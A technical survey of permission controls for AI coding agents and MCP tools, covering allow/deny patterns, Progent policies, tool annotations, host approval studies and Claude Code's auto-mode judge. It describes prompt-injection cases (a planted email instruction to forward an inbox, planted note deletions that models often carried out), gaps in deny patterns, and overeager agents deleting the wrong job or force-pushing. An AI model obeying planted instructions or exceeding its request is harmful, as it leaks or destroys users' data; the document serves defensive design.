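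MCP tools have the same problem when a supplier combines them. GitHub (2025) merged four tools for reviewing code changes into one called `pull_request_review_write`, whose `method` argument determines whether a call creates, submits or deletes a review. Administrators can no longer allow creation and forbid deletion by tool name, as they could before the merger. Claude Code has deny rules that match an argument's value, but for MCP tools it skips these rules if they are in a settings file, so the user has to pass them on the command line.

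The same release shows how a pattern can cover too little. GitHub replaced `get_issue` and `get_issue_comments` with a tool called `issue_read`. An allow rule for `mcp__github__get_*`, which Anthropic uses as an example, matches both of the old names but not the new one, so the agent now has to ask for permission to read the same issues it could read freely before.

Sometimes nobody notices that a tool has been renamed. GitLab's bug report *MCP server* describes a problem that arose when the company renamed `gitlab_search` to `search`. GitLab kept the old name as an alias, so calls to it still worked. But when the software assembled an agent's tools, it compared the agent's stored list with the current names only and dropped anything that didn't match. Agents saved before the change lost their search tool without an error or warning.

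If a tool is renamed, an allowlist that has the old name will block it. This is a nuisance, but the same mismatch in a deny list would be worse, because the renamed tool would become available. Claude Code normally warns users at startup if a deny rule names an unknown tool, but not if the name contains an underscore, as all MCP tool names do.

A company can depend less on the tool names its suppliers choose by assigning its own. Cloudflare's *Tool and prompt aliases for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a service that sits between hosts and MCP servers and lets an administrator rename tools. In Cloudflare's example, `super_cool_tool` becomes `search_customer_records`, which makes a rule that names the tool much easier to review. The new name is still only as accurate as the administrator's knowledge of the tool, and resetting the alias breaks the rules that mention it.

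Shell commands can differ in wording and still do the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of an allow rule meant to let `curl`, a download program, reach addresses on GitHub. If the rule is written with `http`, it won't match an address that starts with `https`. For PowerShell, the Windows shell, the host treats `ls`, `dir` and `gci` as `Get-ChildItem`. This mapping is a tiny hand-made ontology that covers only the common synonyms.

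When an allow rule has such a gap, the user sees an extra prompt. Gaps in deny rules are more serious, and there are known ways around these patterns. Anthropic therefore tells users that a shell deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, calls deny patterns "guardrails against accidents". That seems right, because an agent about to delete a directory by mistake will probably use the usual command.

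### Permission to run an interpreter

The rule `Bash(python *)` lets an agent run any Python program. Such a program can delete files, send data over a network or start other commands, including commands that a deny rule would block if the agent requested them directly. The exact rule `Bash(python tidy.py)` isn't much narrower if the agent can edit `tidy.py`. Several developer tools, such as `npx` and `docker exec`, also run whatever command follows them. Anthropic advises users to include the inner command in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

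No method would let the host work out what every program will do by reading it. Suppose a checker could read any program and always correctly report whether running it will delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to the program's own text. The program stops without deleting anything if the checker reports that it will delete a file, and deletes a file if the checker reports that it won't. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

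Despite these results, a checker can still be useful if it recognises many harmless programs and rejects the rest, as long as its users accept that it will also reject some harmless ones. Claude Code takes this approach to shell commands. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. But it parses only the command line, so it can fully parse `python tidy.py` without checking what the script does.

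Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's wording. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command and any programs it starts can reach. Like the enforcer at the database in the KAoS example, a sandbox acts where the effect occurs. According to UT Austin's slides, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

Many users let their agents run an interpreter. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)` (equivalent to `Bash(python *)`), which are nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits practically anything;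 in the second, about half of them did, or 24% of users.

The 49.5% was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Separately, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for auto mode, its model judge, which sets aside allow rules this broad. The numbers count settings rather than accidents, and a user who runs the agent in an isolated container risks little by allowing `python`. Still, they show that a format that allows narrow rules doesn't lead people to write them. The instructor who prepared the UT Austin slides allows all shell commands, denies about 20 destructive patterns, and tells students not to start that way. For protection, the instructor relies on keeping copies of all important work elsewhere and reviewing the agent's changes.

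### Conditions on arguments

Most tools other than the shell have named arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, and a rule can test these separately. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a permission system around such rules. Each has the form

E t when {conditions}, fallback f

where E is "allow" or "forbid" and t is the name of a tool. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text patterns. The fallback f determines what happens to a blocked call. By default, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

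The check applies "forbid" rules first. A call to tool t with arguments v goes through only if v meets the conditions of no "forbid" rule for t and of at least one "allow" rule for t. All other calls are blocked, as under what KAoS calls a "tyranny".

Because the right conditions depend on the task, Progent has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's weekly to-do email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction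 to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no "allow" rule for sending email, so the host blocks the call.

The planted instruction could also fool the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P doesn't. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would reject. If there are none, the update only removes permissions. Otherwise it needs approval, even if it also removes some.

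This resembles the subsumption test C ⊑ D in KAoS, but the sets contain tool calls instead of kinds of action. The solver can prove that "Slack messages to `alice`" is narrower than "Slack messages to anyone", but not that an email and a Slack message might disclose the same secret.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are for GPT-4o, now an old model, in both roles.

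For these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The main results therefore came from the policies the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. Without updates, the first policy brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

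Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Conditions on a tool's arguments don't help if the model has already allowed the wrong tool.

An allowlist also isn't always enough to determine whether a correct-looking call is safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends an email. The email may be harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but unsafe if it depends on a confidential file and a document from an untrusted source. A rule that checks the recipient treats the two emails alike. The paper's system records what influenced each action, so that rules can refer to it.

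### A tool list for each task

A simpler method restricts tools by name only. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and the list of available tools and selects the ones the task needs. The host then offers the agent only those. In the version *ToolFence* tested, the agent begins with a fresh conversation containing only the task and the selected names.

Having a model choose tools for one task is often easier than writing a permanent allowlist, because the choice doesn't depend on everything a tool might do. If a support employee asks about customer 4417, the agent clearly needs `get_customer` and doesn't need `ledger_sync`, even though nobody has found out what `ledger_sync` does. An instruction planted in the customer's notes can't make the agent call a tool it doesn't have.

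Researchers disagree about how much useful work this method prevents. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for compiling written policies, reports that filtering reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8% but lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed by 20.8 percentage points, to 58.3%. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the attack success rate with filtering was 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of legitimate tasks with filtering and 67.1% without any defence. Shi and colleagues found that filtering was worse than Progent on both measures.

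The samples may be too small to settle this. The *NOMOS* figure for legitimate tasks comes from 48 runs, and the uncertainty interval around the 69.7% is 59.2% to 80.3%, so a sizeable loss is possible there too. The kind of task probably also matters. In Progent's to-do example, the agent learns which tools it needs only after reading the email, so a list written at the start would leave some of them out. If a task requires sending one email, the filter has to leave the email tool available, and an attacker can try to change the recipient.

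The second of these papers also tested a model-written allowlist of names as one component of its auditing system. The allowlist provided much of the system's protection. Alone, it held the success rate of harmful steps to 9.6%, compared with 2.0% for the full system.

### What fixed strings are good for

A string comparison takes almost no time and gives the same answer however persuasive the agent's reasons are. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules. Text in a prompt can therefore change what the model attempts without changing what Claude Code allows. Teams can keep the rules in the same repository as their code and review changes to them. A person can also check a one-line rule in a few seconds, but not an ontology with 100 classes.

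The answers do depend on the software around the rule. Recent versions of Claude Code check the files that a command writes through `tee`, which earlier versions didn't. A user can also install an extension, called a mod, that approves calls despite a deny rule, unless the machine has settings managed by an organization or the user is logged in with a Team or Enterprise account. The matcher also handles more and more special cases, such as the effect of `-delete` and programs that run other programs. Anthropic's programmers did the grounding for each case by hand, as KAoS's programmers did for their enforcers.

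A rule that denies a whole tool avoids most of these complications. Putting plain `Bash` on the deny list requires no pattern, and Claude Code then removes the tool from the model's context. The support company could deny `Bash` and `Monitor` (which also runs commands), allow `mcp__crm__get_customer`, and use the mode that refuses everything unlisted. This would allow the lookup and block the export, the script and the push. For an agent with a narrow job and a few familiar tools, this setup is hard to improve on. However, the rules would still allow `get_customer` if it started forwarding data, and each new tool would stay unavailable until someone added it to the allowlist.

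The results are worse if the agent needs a shell and a changing set of tools. Suppose `ledger_sync` is a new tool from a server whose older tools were all harmless, and the administrator allowed those with the pattern `mcp__ledger__*`. The new tool matches the pattern as soon as the company installs it, so the export runs. With a Progent rule, the administrator could restrict the argument `target` to the company's own addresses, but only if somebody knows what `target` means and which addresses those are.

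The script runs under `Bash(python *)`, whatever it contains. A deny rule for `git push *` blocks the push that would disclose customer records, but it also blocks every ordinary push to the company's private repository. UT Austin's example settings put pushes on the ask list instead. The prompt shows only `git push origin main` and the agent's description of it, though the person who gets it can find out where `origin` leads and what the changes contain.

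## Read-only and destructive labels supplied with tools

An allowlist can't sensibly cover a tool that nobody at the company has examined yet. But the tool's supplier usually knows what it does and can describe this in MCP's tool annotations, introduced in March 2025. If hosts could rely on these annotations, a single rule such as "read-only tools run without approval" would apply to `ledger_sync` on the day the company installed it.

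### Four hints and ten classes

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol consist of a display name and four hints about the tool's behaviour. If the server omits a hint, the host should assume the default value, which is cautious.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additive ones | true |
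| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with external entities | true |

Deleting a customer record is destructive, while creating one is additive. Deleting is also idempotent, because repeating it changes nothing further, whereas adding 10 euros to a balance twice adds 20. Sending an email is harder to label. It adds a message and removes nothing, so a supplier could honestly call it non-destructive, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive.

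Four yes-or-no hints give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but some of them mean the same thing. A read-only tool makes no changes, so it can't make destructive ones, and repeating a call can't add to them. According to Docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations*, the reference page of a Rust library, the destructive hint has meaning only when the read-only hint is false. The same applies to the idempotent hint. Read-only tools therefore differ only in whether they are open-world, which gives two classes, while all three remaining hints matter for tools that modify something:

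2 + 2³ = 10

A tool without annotations belongs to the most dangerous of these ten classes. A host that honours the defaults must treat the tool as one that makes destructive changes, may do more damage if called again, and interacts with the outside world.

An administrator could check rules over ten classes for conflicts by listing the classes each rule covers and looking for overlaps, without a theorem prover. But the company's policy doesn't fit into these classes. The classes have no hierarchy, as those in KAoS do, so an administrator can't add narrower ones. A supplier can put extra labels in the `_meta` field, but an off-the-shelf host won't act on labels it doesn't recognise.

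`openWorldHint` comes closest to the policy's distinction between inside and outside, but its meaning depends on where the server runs. "External" may mean outside the corporate network or outside the user's machine. The hint also doesn't distinguish receiving information from sending it. A web search and a tool that uploads files are both open-world, but only the second is designed to send the company's files out.

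Each label also covers every use of its tool. GitHub's combined review tool can delete reviews, so a cautious supplier has to label it destructive, even though some calls only create a review. A proposed extension called Tool Resolution would let the host send the server the arguments of a planned call and receive labels for that call. This would help with tools that have a few distinct modes, but to label a shell command, the server would have to work out what an arbitrary program does.

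### Why the specification calls them hints

During the discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Basil Hosmer replied that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display name.

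As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host decides how much weight to give them, based on what it knows about the server. The documentation of MCP's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, advising hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

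That advice is stricter than safety requires, because believing a false warning does much less harm than believing a false claim of safety. If a host skips a prompt because an untrusted server labelled its tool read-only, it may let a deletion through. If it adds a prompt because the server labelled the tool destructive, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. A host could therefore accept warnings from any server but accept claims of safety only from trusted ones. A host that follows the defaults already does nearly this, since it treats every unlabelled tool as destructive.

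The compromise doesn't specify how a host should decide which servers to trust. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most hosts treat any installed server as trusted. By that standard, the company has trusted `ledger_sync` since installing it this morning, though nobody checked its labels. A company has better reason to trust the labels on its own internal servers, because its staff write both the tools and the labels.

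### Proposals for more labels

By March 2026, contributors had made five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which they had found they needed when running MCP in production. Another proposed a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add a single flag, one for unsafe output, one for secrets and one for trust.

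The best argument for new labels is that the risk of a tool depends on the other tools in the session. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can steal data by planting an instruction in the untrusted content. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers, and no supplier can know what else a user has installed.

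If every tool had a label for each part of the trifecta, the host could mark a session as tainted once a tool returned untrusted content, and require approval for any later call that could send data out. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested a rule of this kind. The existing hints don't provide enough information for it. `get_customer` reads the company's own database, so its supplier could honestly label it read-only and closed-world, but the rule would also need labels showing that it returns private data and that its notes field contains text a customer may have written.

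The main objection to adding more labels is that they don't help if hosts ignore them. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of the governance proposal that he couldn't see how its labels would change a host's behavior. In March 2026, no MCP host let users filter tools by the existing annotations or displayed them in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on. Developers of autonomous agents often prefer a sandbox to confirmation prompts, while large companies want more labels.

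The maintainers also object to labels that are useful only if they are true. A company that needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out needs network controls or a sandbox, because a server can mislabel its tools. This is a good reason not to rely on labels alone, but a less convincing one against using them to trigger extra caution. A session rule that misses some mislabelled tools can still stop attacks that use correctly labelled ones.

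The proposals have since made little visible progress. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026 set up an interest group, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI, to consider them together, but the group can only recommend changes. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal generally needs a working group to sponsor it before formal review. An interest group can start a working group but can't sponsor a proposal itself. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, though its author can revive it by finding one.

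In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals did not list Tool Resolution or any of the proposals for new annotations as accepted or final. The interest group's charter still had the same open questions, including whether labels should be able to change between calls. The charter of the protocol's security group names interceptors, components that can check messages passing between a host and a server, as the main place to enforce security decisions at run time.

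### How many tools have labels

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from MCP's official public registry. All 400 were packages that users install and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools in total, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

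Of the 194 servers in the sample with at least one tool, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. When a host finds a tool without a label, the server's other tools are usually unlabelled too, so the missing label doesn't suggest that the supplier found that tool hard to classify.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied remote servers, which suppliers run on their own computers and offer over the internet. They asked every remote server in the registry for its list of tools, and 4,838 servers returned lists with a total of 98,291 tools. 26.0% of the tools had no annotations, less than half of Afsar's figure.

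One publisher accounts for much of this difference. It supplied 45.0% of the tools in the crawl and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises to 47.2%. The samples also come from different parts of the registry, since Afsar excluded remote servers and Trofimov and Novikov excluded servers that offer only an installable package. Neither result is a good estimate for MCP as a whole.

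Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found annotations on only 325 (17.5%), a far smaller share than in either of the other two samples. Afsar had found more labels in a small hand-picked set of servers than in the random sample, and concluded that hand-picking makes labels look more common than they are. The GitHub servers were also selected, but fewer of their tools had labels, which suggests that the effect of hand-picking depends on who chooses the servers.

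A tool can also have an annotation that isn't useful. In the crawl, 65.8% of tools had a destructive hint, but most of these were also labelled read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. Excluding the large publisher hardly changes these two figures. Trofimov and Novikov never called the tools or examined their code, so the figures don't show how many destructive tools lack the label.

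### Descriptions that disagree with the code

A label is useful only if the supplier's account of the tool is accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools' descriptions promise with what their code does. A tool counts as inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings. Each has a claimed version, taken from the description, and an actual version, taken from the code. The two versions of the function must match exactly, but the actual effects only have to be among those the description discloses. In one example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. These effects are undisclosed, even if the forecast is correct.

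The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, a program collected the description, the main function and the functions it calls. A language model then compared the description with the code twice, once with a prompt asking whether they were consistent and once with a prompt asking whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers contradicted each other, the model made the final judgment in a third step.

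The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 with usable descriptions. About 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code does, which is often harmless. Some faults were stranger, such as a tool described as a weather forecast whose code looks up exchange rates. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. These matter most for read-only labels, because a supplier who forgets to mention that a tool writes to a file may also forget it when labeling the tool.

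The real number of inconsistent tools may be somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues reviewed 400 of the checker's results by hand. Of the 200 tools it had marked inconsistent, eight were actually consistent, and of the 200 it had marked consistent, five were actually inconsistent. They report from this sample that the checker found 97% of the inconsistent tools. But the sample drew equally from both groups, while in the full collection the checker marked about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent, so it probably missed a larger share of the inconsistent tools there. Scaling up both error rates gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, of which the checker found about 83%, though five missed tools are too few for a precise estimate.

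This study tested descriptions, not annotations, but it is still relevant evidence because the same supplier writes both and the host can't check either against code running on somebody else's computer. Most of the errors may well be unintentional, because developers change the code and forget to update the description. An annotation can go out of date in the same way.

### What hosts do with a destructive label

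Even an accurate label protects users only if the host acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of both servers and hosts to check whether a person has to approve a destructive call. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's, which contrasts destructive changes with additive ones.

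The host can ask the user to approve a call before forwarding it, or the server can ask through *elicitation*, by sending the host a question to show the user. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to either go ahead or refuse, and MCP's specification has no rule for which it should do.

For the server side, Yao and colleagues took the 200 most-starred eligible repositories in the registry and 800 others at random. A program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions or confirmation code. After setting aside 100 tools used to develop the program, the researchers sampled 366 of the flagged ones. Two language models from different companies classified each tool independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the sampled tools as destructive.

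Yao and colleagues checked this classification against the judgments of two people, who classified 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. The people were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had classified as destructive an action that the people thought reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The models also correctly classified the confirmation in 24 tools from copied repositories, most of which the researchers had altered, and in 30 artificial servers.

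The program that flagged tools was much less reliable, missing 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full. Yao and colleagues corrected for this in their main estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation by the server (95% interval, 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither confirmation nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. This split is very uncertain, with an interval of 6% to 44% for tools that have only the label. Another 8.9% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for instance by setting `confirm=true`.

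They examined 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call under each host's default settings. A second agent, from another company, traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all of them.

| What decides by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| The host asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
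| The tool's annotations decide whether to ask | 1 |
| A language model decides | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

The host that decides from annotations is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. It runs a tool without asking if the tool has a non-destructive label and is also labelled either read-only or closed-world. Writing D, R and O for the destructive, read-only and open-world hints, the condition is

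¬D ∧ (R ∨ ¬O)

A web search labelled read-only and non-destructive therefore runs without an approval prompt, and so does a tool that adds rows to a closed database. A tool that posts new messages to an outside service needs approval, even if its supplier labels it non-destructive.

In 39 of the 41 hosts, a destructive label changed nothing. Hosts that ask the user do so with or without the label, and hosts with no approval step ignore it. The exceptions are Codex CLI and Qwen Code, the host in which a language model decides. VS Code, a code editor with a built-in agent, is among the 39 but does respond to the read-only label. It asks before ordinary MCP calls but skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only. It is a little worrying that the read-only label has more influence there than the destructive one, because it removes a safeguard.

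Yao and colleagues also tested planted instructions to delete a note, using four of the software kits. Four of five low-cost models deleted the note in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never deleted it in 240 runs. On a server whose only safeguard was the destructive label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded.

### Asking unless a label promises safety

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and weighted the tools to represent the flagged tools in the registry. The host did not enforce human approval by default in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications and 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts.

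This result depends heavily on which applications are included. Because servers rarely request approval, the share is close to the fraction of applications with no approval step, 16 out of 25. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, although Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for these seven. The figures also count every pair equally, so they don't measure how often people use each application or how many destructive calls run without approval.

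Some of the gap arises because each side expects the other to ask the user for approval. One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to provide one. The makers of software kits leave approval to the people who build applications with the kits. If every host relayed elicitation questions, the unapproved share for applications would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because few servers send any. If every destructive tool without another way to reach the user refused to run unless elicitation worked, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal.

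If every host followed the protocol's own defaults and asked for approval unless a tool's label declared it read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall much further, to 5.4%. The remaining tools are destructive but labeled safe, and have no confirmation by the server. This figure covers only tools that the program flagged. Including those it missed raises the share to at least 10.6% for all hosts.

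The 5.4% is also the closest figure in the study to a false-negative rate for safe labels, but it is not a count of dishonest labels. Yao and colleagues assume that servers are honest, and they count sending a message as destructive, which MCP's definition might not. The classifying models also counted some reversible actions as destructive. An attacker who writes a server can label all its tools read-only and avoid the prompt.

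The rule would give users many more approval prompts. Among pairs with a flagged tool that turned out to be harmless, the share needing the user's approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% for applications. Some caution about flagged tools is reasonable because they look dangerous, but the rule would also require approval for ordinary lookups whenever the supplier hadn't labelled them. In Afsar's sample, at least 58.8% of tools of all kinds would need approval every time, and a user who has to approve most calls will probably stop reading the prompts.

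Suppliers could reduce that number by labelling their harmless tools, but they have little reason to while hosts treat labelled and unlabelled tools alike. Adopting the rule would give them a reason, but it would also reward suppliers for calling a doubtful tool safe. Yao and colleagues mention a stricter version that skips the prompt only for read-only tools. Tools wrongly labelled non-destructive would then still trigger a prompt, but there would be even more questions.

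### The four calls

The supplier of `get_customer` labels it read-only, non-destructive and closed-world, so VS Code and Codex CLI would both run it without a prompt. If the tool started forwarding records to an external service, an honest supplier would change the closed-world label to open-world but might keep the other two, since the tool still wouldn't change the database. Neither host would prompt the user after that change, because both allow read-only, non-destructive tools to run even if they are open-world.

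If `ledger_sync` has no annotations, Codex CLI asks before the export, and the 16 applications without an approval step send the records. But the supplier can fairly label the tool non-destructive, because it copies data without deleting any. If the supplier runs `hub-2` and considers it part of its own service, it may also label the tool closed-world. Codex CLI would then let the customer records leave the company without asking, even though every label is defensible from the supplier's point of view.

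Hosts usually provide `bash` themselves, so it has no MCP annotations. If a server offered a shell as a tool, its supplier would have to label it destructive and open-world, because some commands are. The host would then ask the user before running either `python tidy.py` or a command that only lists files, because both would carry the same label.

A supplier could offer a separate tool that only runs `git push`. An ordinary push adds commits, but a forced push can overwrite the remote repository's history, so a cautious supplier would label the tool destructive. The label would be the same for a push to the company's private repository and for one that publishes customer records. A host that asks the user for approval before running destructive tools would ask in both cases.

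## Language models that judge actions against written policies

A person could tell those two pushes apart by looking at the repository, the changes and the user's request. A model judge is supposed to consider the same information before each tool call, and its written policy can include rules that no pattern can express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that people write in instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. The controls could cover 16.6% of the rules according to an automated classifier, and human labels suggested the real share was lower. They can't cover "Never commit secrets", for example, because permission patterns don't inspect what a commit contains.

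The judge described in the most published detail is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode.

### One call through auto mode

Suppose a developer at the support company asks Claude Code to "clean up the pull request", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The agent requests `git push --force origin billing-fix`. The forced push could erase a colleague's work on the branch. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* and the company's earlier account of the design, the call goes through these steps:

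1. Claude Code compares the call with the user's deny, ask and allow rules, and a match normally settles the matter. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python*)`, which many users have. Narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply. Here no rule matches.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory. A push is neither.
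3. The judge makes a fast first decision by producing a single token, which means either "block" or "allow". Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs.
4. If it flags the call, the judge goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the last instruction differs from step 3, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation.

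If the judge blocks the push, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the judge reads

Claude Code's judge receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because a capable agent could persuade the judge to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might claim that it owns a branch when it is only guessing.

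Claude Code also removes tool results from the judge's input, since planted instructions usually enter a session through them. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send credentials to a web address. The judge never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions.

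Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. The judge did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the judge also hides where a value came from. In one of Anthropic's logged incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the user never mentioned a job number, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the number through a query or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against prompt injection.

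When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the whole task looks authorized. The judge therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally its report.

### How denials and exceptions combine

The judge's policy has a fixed part, which explains how to work out an action's real effect and how to interpret what the user authorized. It also has four lists that users and organizations can extend. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends writing the entries as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer.

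The `environment` list names trusted repositories, domains and services. By default, it includes only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it. `hard_deny` lists actions the judge must always block. `soft_deny` lists actions it should block unless an exception or an explicit request from the user permits them, and `allow` lists the exceptions.

Let H, S and A mean that the call matches an entry in `hard_deny`, `soft_deny` and `allow`, and let U mean that the user explicitly asked for this exact action. The judge should block the call if

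H ∨ (S ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬U)

The forced push matches a built-in soft denial, so S is true. "Clean up the pull request" doesn't make U true, but "force-push billing-fix" does. A language model decides whether each term in the formula is true by reading prose, even though the formula looks as precise as anything in KAoS.

Exact rules apply before the judge sees a call. Neither a persuasive request nor an `allow` entry can lift an exact deny rule. However, a narrow exact allow rule can let through an action that the judge would have had to block under `hard_deny`. The setting `classifyAllShell` closes most of this gap by suspending all allow rules for shell commands, but every command that those rules would have approved instantly then has to wait for the judge.

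Developers can add entries to an organization's lists but can't remove any. They can still weaken the policy, because a developer's `allow` entry overrides the organization's `soft_deny`. Anthropic therefore recommends exact deny rules in centrally managed settings for actions that must never run. Administrators can also easily delete built-in rules by accident, because a `hard_deny` list without the entry `$defaults` replaces the built-in list, including its rule against sending data out.

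### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
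|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

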